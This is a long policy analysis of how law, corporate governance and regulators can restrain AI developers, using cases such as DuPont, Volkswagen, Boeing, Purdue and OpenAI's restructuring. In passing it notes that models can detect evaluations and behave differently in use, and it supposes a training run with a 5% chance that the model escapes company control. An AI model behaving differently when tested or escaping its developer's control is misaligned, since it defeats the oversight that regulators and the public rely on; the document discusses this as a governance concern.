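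A second veto helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If a company and a government each independently blocked half of all dangerous projects, a quarter would get through. But if both are mainly afraid of losing to China, they will tend to approve the same projects, and the second veto will add little. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive describes the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down.

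The company's veto also gets weaker as the number of companies grows. Bostrom acknowledges that if one company gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it instead. The government's veto covers every company in its territory, but officials have to be willing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. It never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Bostrom also says that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company.

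Some parts of the model would make restraint harder. To reassure investors, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, and the company might keep data centres and even model weights abroad so that no government could seize everything. Those precautions would protect a malicious owner as well as an honest one. Bostrom also wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but owning shares might also lead them to oppose an expensive safety law.

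### Companies with political power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested to control political power. If AI progress became fast enough, the first company to build AGI might be able to overpower states. Its chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive because courts, banks and employees will recognise the dismissal. A chief executive who could use AI systems to operate without any of them would have little reason to leave.

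But Forethought also considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI project to become a world government. A company starts with far less force than the state it operates in, and the state can monitor it and take it over. Both claims can be true if they apply at different times. A government can overrule a developer today, and the objection describes what might happen if it waited too long. Laws that limit training while the state is clearly stronger would therefore do more good than laws that take effect once a dangerous model exists.

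Another objection is that the profit motive corrupts. A company tends to promote people who bring in money and wear down those who object, so decent employees can together do harm that few of them would have chosen alone. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, the founders of AI companies had similar doubts about profit, so some adopted unusually ambitious governance structures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one such structure.

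A defender of Bostrom's model can reply that officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions, so the objection holds only if there is some reason to think companies are worse. One possible reason is that profitable harm can be large and hard for outsiders to see. Chen and Wittry (2026) argue in *Production and Externalities* that many decisions about what a company makes and how it sells it are difficult to observe and regulate. Their example is drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively, causing addiction and overdoses whose social costs far exceeded the companies' legal liabilities.

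The profit motive also makes deterrence possible. But a company that obeys the law because breaking it is expensive will look for ways around the law when that is cheaper than complying. So premise 2 supports the optimistic view only where penalties are large enough and the government can detect a breach.

### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues challenge the assumption that involving more people in a decision leads to more restraint. In their view, people lose control of AI because they give it away, not because AI takes it. They delegate one decision after another until nobody is in a position to say no. Companies decide what to build, outside evaluators can warn but not stop them, investors mostly reward speed, and governments can act only within their borders. Each has some influence, but each can say that someone else should have acted.

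How well an organisation's members can restrain it depends largely on how it combines their objections. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of objecting to a dangerous training run, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance that someone will is about 65%. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. If stopping the run takes a majority, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. A listed company is more like the majority case. Its many shareholders, lenders and employees are a safeguard only if some of them can halt a project by themselves, or can persuade someone who can.

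As a remedy, they propose that each developer first publicly name the person who can stop a training run or a release, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Later, a contract would give the power to an outside supervisor whom the developer could not dismiss. They accept that a contract would bind only willing developers and that the others would need a statute. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this remedy, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

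A law that names a responsible officer would also strengthen deterrence, because prosecutors would know whom to charge even when responsibility is divided. But it could make officers too cautious, or lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how an officer reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

### Whether one well-meaning owner could stop more easily

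One well-meaning owner might be safer than a company with a million shareholders if diffuse control means that nobody can stop a training run. That owner could cancel one in an afternoon. Bostrom imagines a listed company telling stock market analysts that it gave up billions of dollars because its models had a 40% chance of being conscious. He thinks such a decision would be easier in a private company whose investors shared its values.

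Pollution data suggest that whether a company is listed may matter less than whether someone with power over it cares about the harm. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared greenhouse gas emissions from US companies between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, even after accounting for industry, location and other differences. This counts against the idea that listing alone makes a company more law-abiding. But private companies with financial sponsors, such as private equity funds, did no better than listed ones. Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, which Shive and Forster interpret as a sign that oversight helps.

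A well-meaning owner still controls only one developer. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in *Management Science*, makes the generous assumptions that safe AGI is possible and that some funders will pay for it even at the expense of profit. Even so, it concludes that such governance cannot control AGI, because a developer with these funders cannot prevent the harm from unrestricted products that its profit-seeking rivals release.

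Outsiders also can't be sure what an owner wants, or will want in ten years. The owner might die, sell the company or become convinced the danger has passed, and nobody inside the company could overrule what the owner or a successor then decided. One person's control makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and the better chance of a very good outcome doesn't justify the added risk when the worst outcomes are irreversible.

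A law that bound every developer would help a well-meaning owner more than any change in ownership would. Today, an owner who stops development may lose years of work and a place at the frontier while rivals continue. If rivals had to stop too, the owner would lose much less. The law would also bind developers whose owners would never have stopped by choice.

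## How companies in other industries have responded to safety law

If premise 2 is right that companies obey the law when breaking it is costly, we should see this in the record of other dangerous industries. Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often companies comply. They leave out undiscovered breaches, which makes companies look more compliant than they are, and the many firms that obeyed, which makes companies look less compliant.

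Broader counts suggest that corporate offences are common and that a few firms commit many of them. The sociologists Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager examined federal enforcement against 582 of the largest US corporations in 1975 and 1976. About 60% faced at least one action, and 38 manufacturers accounted for roughly half of all manufacturers' violations. In 2021 the US deputy attorney general said that between 10% and 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. These figures include only the cases that officials chose to bring, and firms with more factories get more inspections. Still, they are evidence against the idea that one penalty is usually enough to make a company comply. In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of corporate deterrence and found that combinations of measures reduced offending,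 while most single measures had little measurable effect.

### What polluting was worth to DuPont

DuPont, a listed chemical company, made Teflon using PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in the environment and accumulates in human blood. The US chemicals law of 1976 exempted substances already on the market from testing unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence of a substantial risk, and the agency depended on companies to report that evidence.

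In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its plant in West Virginia. The heads of its business units met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it but burn off the emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents to work out whether DuPont saved money by polluting instead of building an incinerator. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in 1984 money. Their deliberately low estimate of the harm, which counted only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearby, was $369 million. The incinerator was therefore worth building for society. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017, but at the 9.8% interest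 rate of the time, payments that far off were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Under the deterrence condition, the incinerator made sense for shareholders only if the chance of getting caught was above about 19%.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers would have estimated a lower chance of being caught. The case against the company depended on four lucky events, including the involvement of a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and a new legal doctrine in West Virginia. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%. This calculation is limited because it covers only one way DuPont could have been exposed. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered lighter penalties to companies that reported chemical risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been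 withholding many such reports without being caught.

The delay in payment mattered as much as the chance of getting caught. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at a 7.4% chance.

The prospect of liability also gave DuPont a reason not to learn more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI developer that must report the dangers it knows about has the same reason to avoid tests that might reveal new ones, unless the law also requires those tests.

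Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because its reputation made serious misconduct seem unlikely, and they do not claim the case is typical. They suggest requiring proof that persistent chemicals are safe before they are used, since the damage is irreversible. But they concede that Europe's more cautious rules have not yet controlled this family of chemicals either.

### Approval on the company's own evidence

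Volkswagen and Boeing both needed approval before they could sell their products, and both deceived the authority that gave it.

US regulators approved diesel cars on the basis of laboratory tests. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected the tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after the EPA and California said they would not approve its 2016 diesels. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in US penalties. Its total costs passed €30 billion, and two employees went to prison in the United States.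 Europe then added on-road emissions tests.

AI developers could have a similar problem even if no one intends to cheat. Models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, so one that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

In Boeing's case the hidden danger was MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises the majority staff's findings. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus plane. It did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four. In several instances, Boeing employees authorised to do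 certification work on the FAA's behalf failed to pass on possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government in January 2021 but agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay nearly $250 million in fines, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), and to set up a $500 million fund for the victims' relatives. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme for preventing fraud, that a judge rejected a plea deal that December, and that the department agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in return, Fortune (2025) reported, and could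 choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The judge dismissed the charge because he had no authority to reject the deal, though he wrote that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Claims Journal (2025). The victims' families lost their appeal in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

The FAA's power to withhold permission cost Boeing far more than the fines did. The agency grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put the company's losses in the billions. The FAA also restricted Boeing's authority to certify newly built planes as airworthy. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped production at 38 of the jets a month (Aero Corner, *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737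 MAX and 787*). Boeing regained its full certifying authority only in July 2026, after an eight-month review in which its own checks and the FAA's gave comparable results (AVweb, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

The approval process became stricter. The smallest version of the plane, the MAX 7, won approval in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work in the safety-critical areas. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the MAX 10 followed in October. But the panel blew out more than three years after the grounding ended, so even a very expensive grounding had not made Boeing's factories reliable.

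An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate safety checks to company staff, as the FAA did, because a developer's staff usually know its models better than anyone in government. Boeing's history is a reason to limit company staff to routine checks and have people from outside the company run the tests that approval depends on.

### Steamboats and red flags

Inspectors also need to know what to look for. In 1838, after a boiler explosion killed about 150 people near Cincinnati, Congress required steamboats to obtain an inspection licence. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who had to decide for themselves what counted as safe. Explosions continued. An act of 1852 specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required pilots to hold licences, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed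 more than a thousand people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, with power to limit how many passengers a boat could carry.

Britain regulated early cars too strictly. Its Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the rules also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament repealed the flag rule in 1896, and some commentators blame the delay for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars.

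*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, concludes from such cases that regulation of new technology succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt. A handful of cases can't prove that all three are necessary, but the point about adaptation clearly applies to AI. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The note cites a projection that the cost of that much computation would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would have let an agency change the computation threshold but not lower the cost threshold, so equally powerful models would no longer have been covered as chips got cheaper.

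### Permission to sell a drug

Under the US food and drug law of 1906, the government could generally act against a dangerous medicine only after it went on sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Richardson-Merrell's record shows the strength and main weakness of this rule. In 1960 the company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but fewer than 20 are known in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors as part of supposed trials. Also in 1960, the FDA approved the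 company's cholesterol drug MER/29 on the basis of falsified animal data. The drug caused cataracts. The company withdrew it in 1962, and the criminal fines totaled $80,000.

Established drug companies almost never sell a new prescription medicine openly without approval. They could hardly do so, because pharmacies would not stock it and insurers would not pay for it. Cloud companies and business customers could similarly help enforce a rule against releasing an unapproved AI model. But nobody outside the developer plays that role when its staff use a model internally.

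The rule is expensive and slow. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, usually after many years, and patients wait that long for the drugs that work.

### Permits for driverless cars

California requires a permit to run driverless cars and can suspend it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and accusing the company of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Within two days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its fines for incomplete or false reporting eventually came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than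 $10 billion on the business, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxis. It cited cost and competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

Fortune reported that California barred Alphabet's Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways in November 2026, after several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

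Waymo went further than it had to, presumably because the same software drives its cars everywhere and other authorities could have followed California. Stopping can also reduce safety. According to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the difference is similar on freeways, some passengers are now less safe.

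In these cases, regulators who could withhold permission usually changed a company's behaviour faster than prosecutors who had to prove a crime. Volkswagen confessed when it was about to lose a year's sales, and Cruise stopped within days, but Boeing's criminal case lasted almost five years and ended without a trial. The regulators were much worse at detecting deception, because they often relied on what the company told them. The comparison also somewhat favours permits, since crashes on public roads are hard to hide. An AI training run produces no such public evidence, so a permit system for training would need its own way to detect breaches.

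### Companies with a dominant owner

The Sackler family owned all of Purdue Pharma, a private company that sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The FDA approved the drug in 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release was believed to reduce abuse. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading marketing and agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to lesser offences and avoided prison.

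Purdue went on breaking the law, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to further federal felonies. Prosecutors did not charge any of the Sacklers, the family that owned the company, in either criminal case. Between the two pleas the family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue, much of which went to taxes. The Sacklers seem to have responded to the first penalty more by protecting their money than by changing the business. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, it could not pay most of what it owed. The Supreme Court rejected a settlement in 2024 because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits without the consent of everyone with a claim. In November 2025 a judge approved a new one, under which the family gives up the company and pays up to $7 billion over 15 years.

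Musk's dispute with the SEC shows how he responds to a penalty, although it concerned investors rather than safety. In August 2018 he tweeted that he was considering taking the carmaker Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud, and he settled within days without admitting wrongdoing. He paid $20 million, about a thousandth of his fortune, and Tesla paid the same amount. He also had to give up the chairmanship for at least three years and get a company lawyer's approval before tweeting about certain matters. When later asked about the tweet, he said it was "worth it".

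The settlement's term about the chairmanship worked, and someone other than Musk has chaired Tesla since. The term about his tweets largely failed. The SEC went back to court in 2019 over a tweet about car production, and the dispute ended with a more detailed list of topics that needed approval. The SEC later told Tesla that more tweets had gone out without that approval. Musk asked the courts to end the arrangement and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2024. The two terms differed in that other people could carry out the first, while the second relied on Tesla's lawyers to restrain their own chief executive.

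Breaches occurred under every kind of ownership, but the consequences for the people in charge varied.

| Company | Who had control | What happened to those in charge |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Dispersed, with one holder of about a fifth of the shares | Most had retired or died before the large payments |
| Boeing | Dispersed | The board dismissed the chief executive in December 2019 |
| Volkswagen | The Porsche and Piëch families, with just over half the votes | The chief executive resigned within a week of the EPA's announcement |
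| Cruise | General Motors | The chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension |
| Purdue | The Sackler family | The family left the board by 2019 but kept ownership during the bankruptcy |
| Tesla | Musk, with about a fifth of the shares | Musk gave up the chair and stayed chief executive |

At Boeing, Volkswagen and Cruise, the chief executives worked for someone else and quickly lost their jobs. This was true even at Volkswagen, which is family-controlled, because the families did not manage it themselves. At Purdue and Tesla, the dominant owners kept most of their power. Six cases chosen for their notoriety can't show how much ownership matters in general. Shive and Forster's comparison of emissions at public and private firms is better evidence of that. None of these owners seems to have wanted people to be harmed, so the cases also don't show what the law could do about a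 malicious owner.

SpaceX is a more direct comparison, because Musk controls it and it needs a licence from the FAA to launch rockets. In December 2020 it launched a Starship prototype without showing that the risk to the public from an explosion was within the legal limit. The FAA halted tests that could endanger the public until SpaceX had investigated, and afterwards required an inspector to be present at launches. After a Starship flight wrecked the launch pad in April 2023, SpaceX waited seven months for permission to fly again, although Musk said publicly for part of that time that the rocket was ready. Musk had treated a fine as unimportant, but he waited for a licence, probably because launching without one would have put all his later launches at risk.

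## What directors owe, and who can enforce it

Premise 3 is that existing law already imposes some duties and sets some prices. Corporate law is an obvious place to look for the duties because it applies to every company and needs no new agency, but it relies mostly on shareholders for enforcement.

Suppose a developer's safety staff send the directors a memo warning that a planned training run is dangerous. They estimate a 5% chance that the model will escape the company's control. The chief executive thinks the risk is much smaller and says a rival is only three months behind. The directors read the memo, question both sides for an afternoon and approve the run. A shareholder with 1,000 shares objects.

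A shareholder's main option is a derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf against its directors or officers. Any damages go to the company, so harm to people outside the company counts only as far as it costs the company money. Before suing, the shareholder must ask the board to sue or convince the court that asking would be futile.

### Why the shareholder would probably lose

*AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) describes the business judgment rule, which protects directors from personal liability if they act in good faith, with reasonable care and in the company's best interests. Courts generally won't review the decision itself, because judges are poorly placed to second-guess business decisions years later and because directors who had to pay for every failed risk would stop taking risks.

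In the example, a judge would ask whether the directors had a personal stake in the run and whether they had informed themselves. The safety memo helps them because it shows they knew about the risk. They would be in a weaker position if they had approved the run without reading the memo. But most large Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so to win damages the shareholder would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

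The same rule would make it just as hard for an investor to sue the directors if they cancelled the run and the share price fell. Ordinary corporate law lets a board stop a dangerous project but rarely requires it to.

### The duty to watch for danger

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company, and shareholders have had some success enforcing this duty. Under a 1996 Delaware decision about the healthcare company Caremark, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings, but not merely for doing the job badly. Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) quotes a judge who called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on.

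Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit because managers had reported to the board on the company's operations. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no board-level process for addressing food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety.

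Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after the 737 MAX crashes. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) recounts the shareholders' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The board first formally discussed the October 2018 crash that December, giving five minutes to a legal memo that included the crash and ten minutes to compliance risks in general. In February 2019 it decided to delay any internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second plane crashed less than a month later. In April the directors spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX and critically assessed its MCAS software for the first time.

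A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) reports that the court let the case against the directors proceed on both grounds, a missing reporting system and ignored warnings. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A director who expects an insurer to pay has less to fear from a suit, though few would want a judgment like this one to describe their meetings.

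This duty would help the shareholder in the example if the memo had never reached the board because nobody had arranged for such warnings to get there. A developer can avoid that problem by having a committee that hears from the safety staff regularly. The duty is worth having, but it works mainly as an internal duty to inform, so directors who have heard the warning can still approve the run.

### When the run would break a law

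A shareholder has a stronger claim if a statute forbids the training run. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of a collapse in subprime mortgages. It attributed the losses to business risk, which directors may take, and distinguished them from losses caused by illegal conduct. Without a statute, a court could easily treat a dangerous but lawful training run as a business risk too. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation, which made it easier to argue that their boards should have been monitoring safety.

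Directors may not have a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. The Delaware Code lets a company define its purpose as any lawful act or activity, so a plan to profit from crime falls outside what the company may do. In 2011 the Court of Chancery applied this idea to Massey Energy, where a coal mine explosion had killed 29 people. The court wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly having it seek profit by violating the law.

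This matters most when a penalty is too small to deter the company. In the earlier example of a law requiring outside tests, the developer came out ahead by skipping them if its chance of being caught was only 30%. Its directors are not allowed to make that choice, because the business judgment rule does not protect a decision to break the law knowingly and no charter can excuse them from damages for it. If the government discovered the breach and fined the company $8 billion, shareholders could try to recover the loss from the directors personally. No director could pay that much, but the prospect of losing everything they own could deter them.

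California's Senate Bill 53 might already work this way, since it binds a large developer to its own published framework. If that framework ruled out the run in the example and the directors knowingly approved it anyway, the risk of personal liability could worry them more than the state's maximum fine of $1 million. They could avoid that risk by changing the framework first, or reduce it by getting a lawyer's opinion that the framework allowed the run, which would make a knowing breach hard to prove. Shareholders also can't sue over a breach they never learn about.

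So premise 3 depends partly on premise 4, because corporate law constrains directors most on safety once a legislature has written a rule they must obey.

### Balancing profit against the public

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have a duty that sounds more promising. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose.

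The code doesn't say how much weight each of these should get. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. By the same logic, they could give it nearly all the weight. A court must accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. In the example, the directors could say that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier to influence how others behave. Many reasonable people believe that, so the shareholder would almost certainly lose.

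Shareholders can sue more easily at a listed company. A suit over the balancing duty normally requires plaintiffs who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares, or at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when it was still private, so 2% was worth $7.6 billion. Listing lowered the threshold to $2 million. An ordinary pension fund can now meet it, though the shareholder with 1,000 shares would probably need to join with others.

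People who would be hurt if the model escaped can't sue over the balance unless they own enough shares. The code states that directors owe them no duty on account of their interests. The rule has a practical reason, which is that advanced AI could affect almost everyone and people want incompatible things from it. If anyone affected could sue, a court might receive one suit to delay a model and another to release it. But the duty exists partly for the benefit of the people with the most at stake, and they have to rely on investors to enforce it.

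The balancing duty is more useful as a defence for directors who already want to stop. If Anthropic's board gave up billions of dollars by cancelling the run, shareholders who cared only about money would have very little chance of winning damages.

### Bodies that can overrule investors

A company can also choose people who will put the mission first and give them power over it. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually warn that these guardians will give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also go too far, harming investors and defeating their own purpose.

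Their main precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When buying it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board with authority over the company's social mission and brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, by the board's account, its objections saved a factory in Vermont.

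In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the occupied territories. Several US states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Rising costs and a failed takeover bid also hurt the shares, so the dispute can't account for the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. By early 2026 Ben & Jerry's had a new owner, which had imposed term limits and a new code of conduct, and all the independent directors had gone. Those directors are challenging the changes in court.

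Fried and Reiter interpret the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 in much the same way. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". When an executive told the directors that they could not let the company die, one replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which forced the board to take Altman back. Most of the directors then left, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman, but if they did it for safety, the dismissal appears to have backfired.

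Two cases are thin evidence, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In both, the guardians attempted something that others could undo, because Unilever ran the ice cream business and OpenAI's staff could work elsewhere. A decision to withhold one dangerous model might be easier to sustain than the dismissal of a popular chief executive, because employees who left could not lawfully take the weights with them. But they could take what they had learned, and Fried and Reiter think this possibility may already deter OpenAI's current directors.

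Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better for investors than OpenAI's. OpenAI's foundation can block actions that bear on safety, and investors cannot end its control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such veto, and its trustees are always allowed to consider profit. Stockholders can also change the trust by supermajority, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think this power makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, but also makes it harder for the trustees to protect the public. They wrote before Anthropic's October registration statement. If Mowshowitz reads that document correctly, the trustees may now have more to fear from founders and employees than from Wall Street.

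There is still a good case for such bodies. Trustees who learned of the safety memo in the example could replace the directors without having to prove bad faith or wait for an accident. They could also act on information that no regulator has, in a field where the law is slow to catch up. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this benefit. They expect investors would hesitate to remove guardians when humanity was actually at risk. That seems right if everyone can see the danger, but in the example the chief executive denies it, and investors might well believe the chief executive.

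The bigger problem is that companies don't have to create these bodies, and few do. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior figures who left OpenAI after the crisis, did not create one at their new companies, according to Gioino. Guardians, like a well-meaning owner, can also restrain only their own company.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

Public officials insisted on guardians in the case of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015 and planned in 2024 to free its business from the nonprofit's control. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so she was representing everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

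Both could have challenged the plan in court, and a long delay would have put some of OpenAI's funding at risk. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI dropped its original plan and, in October 2025, accepted conditions from both states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them.

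- On safety and security issues, the operating company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can order precautions, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the operating company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
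- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weaker right to appoint directors.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

These are real safety rules, and the two states obtained them without an AI statute. If OpenAI's board approved the training run in the example, the directors could not lawfully defend it by citing the revenue it would bring. They could still argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival did it first, and that argument would often lead to the same decision. The memorandum expressly mentions the committee's power to halt releases but not training, but it also gives the committee the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which could cover a training run.

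The attorney general can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over a breach, so enforcement doesn't depend on a shareholder. Both sides must consent in writing to end the agreement. Neither state reviews models itself. Both rely on a committee of the nonprofit's board, and most of that board also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect. Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, from a campaign that opposed the original plan, quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the terms.

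The method also has little use with other companies. The states had this power because a charity controlled OpenAI's business and needed to change its structure. No charity controls SpaceX, Meta or Anthropic, so a state that wanted the same terms from them would have to pass a law.

### States that make it harder for shareholders to sue

States compete to be companies' legal homes, and some have recently done so by protecting directors. In 2025 Delaware limited the records that shareholders may inspect before suing, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The shareholders who sued Boeing's directors relied heavily on records obtained through such an inspection. Today they could still get the minutes, but might not get many of the emails. The same law made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals with the company from challenge.

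In Nevada a shareholder generally has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law before a director must pay damages. In 2025 the state also narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders.

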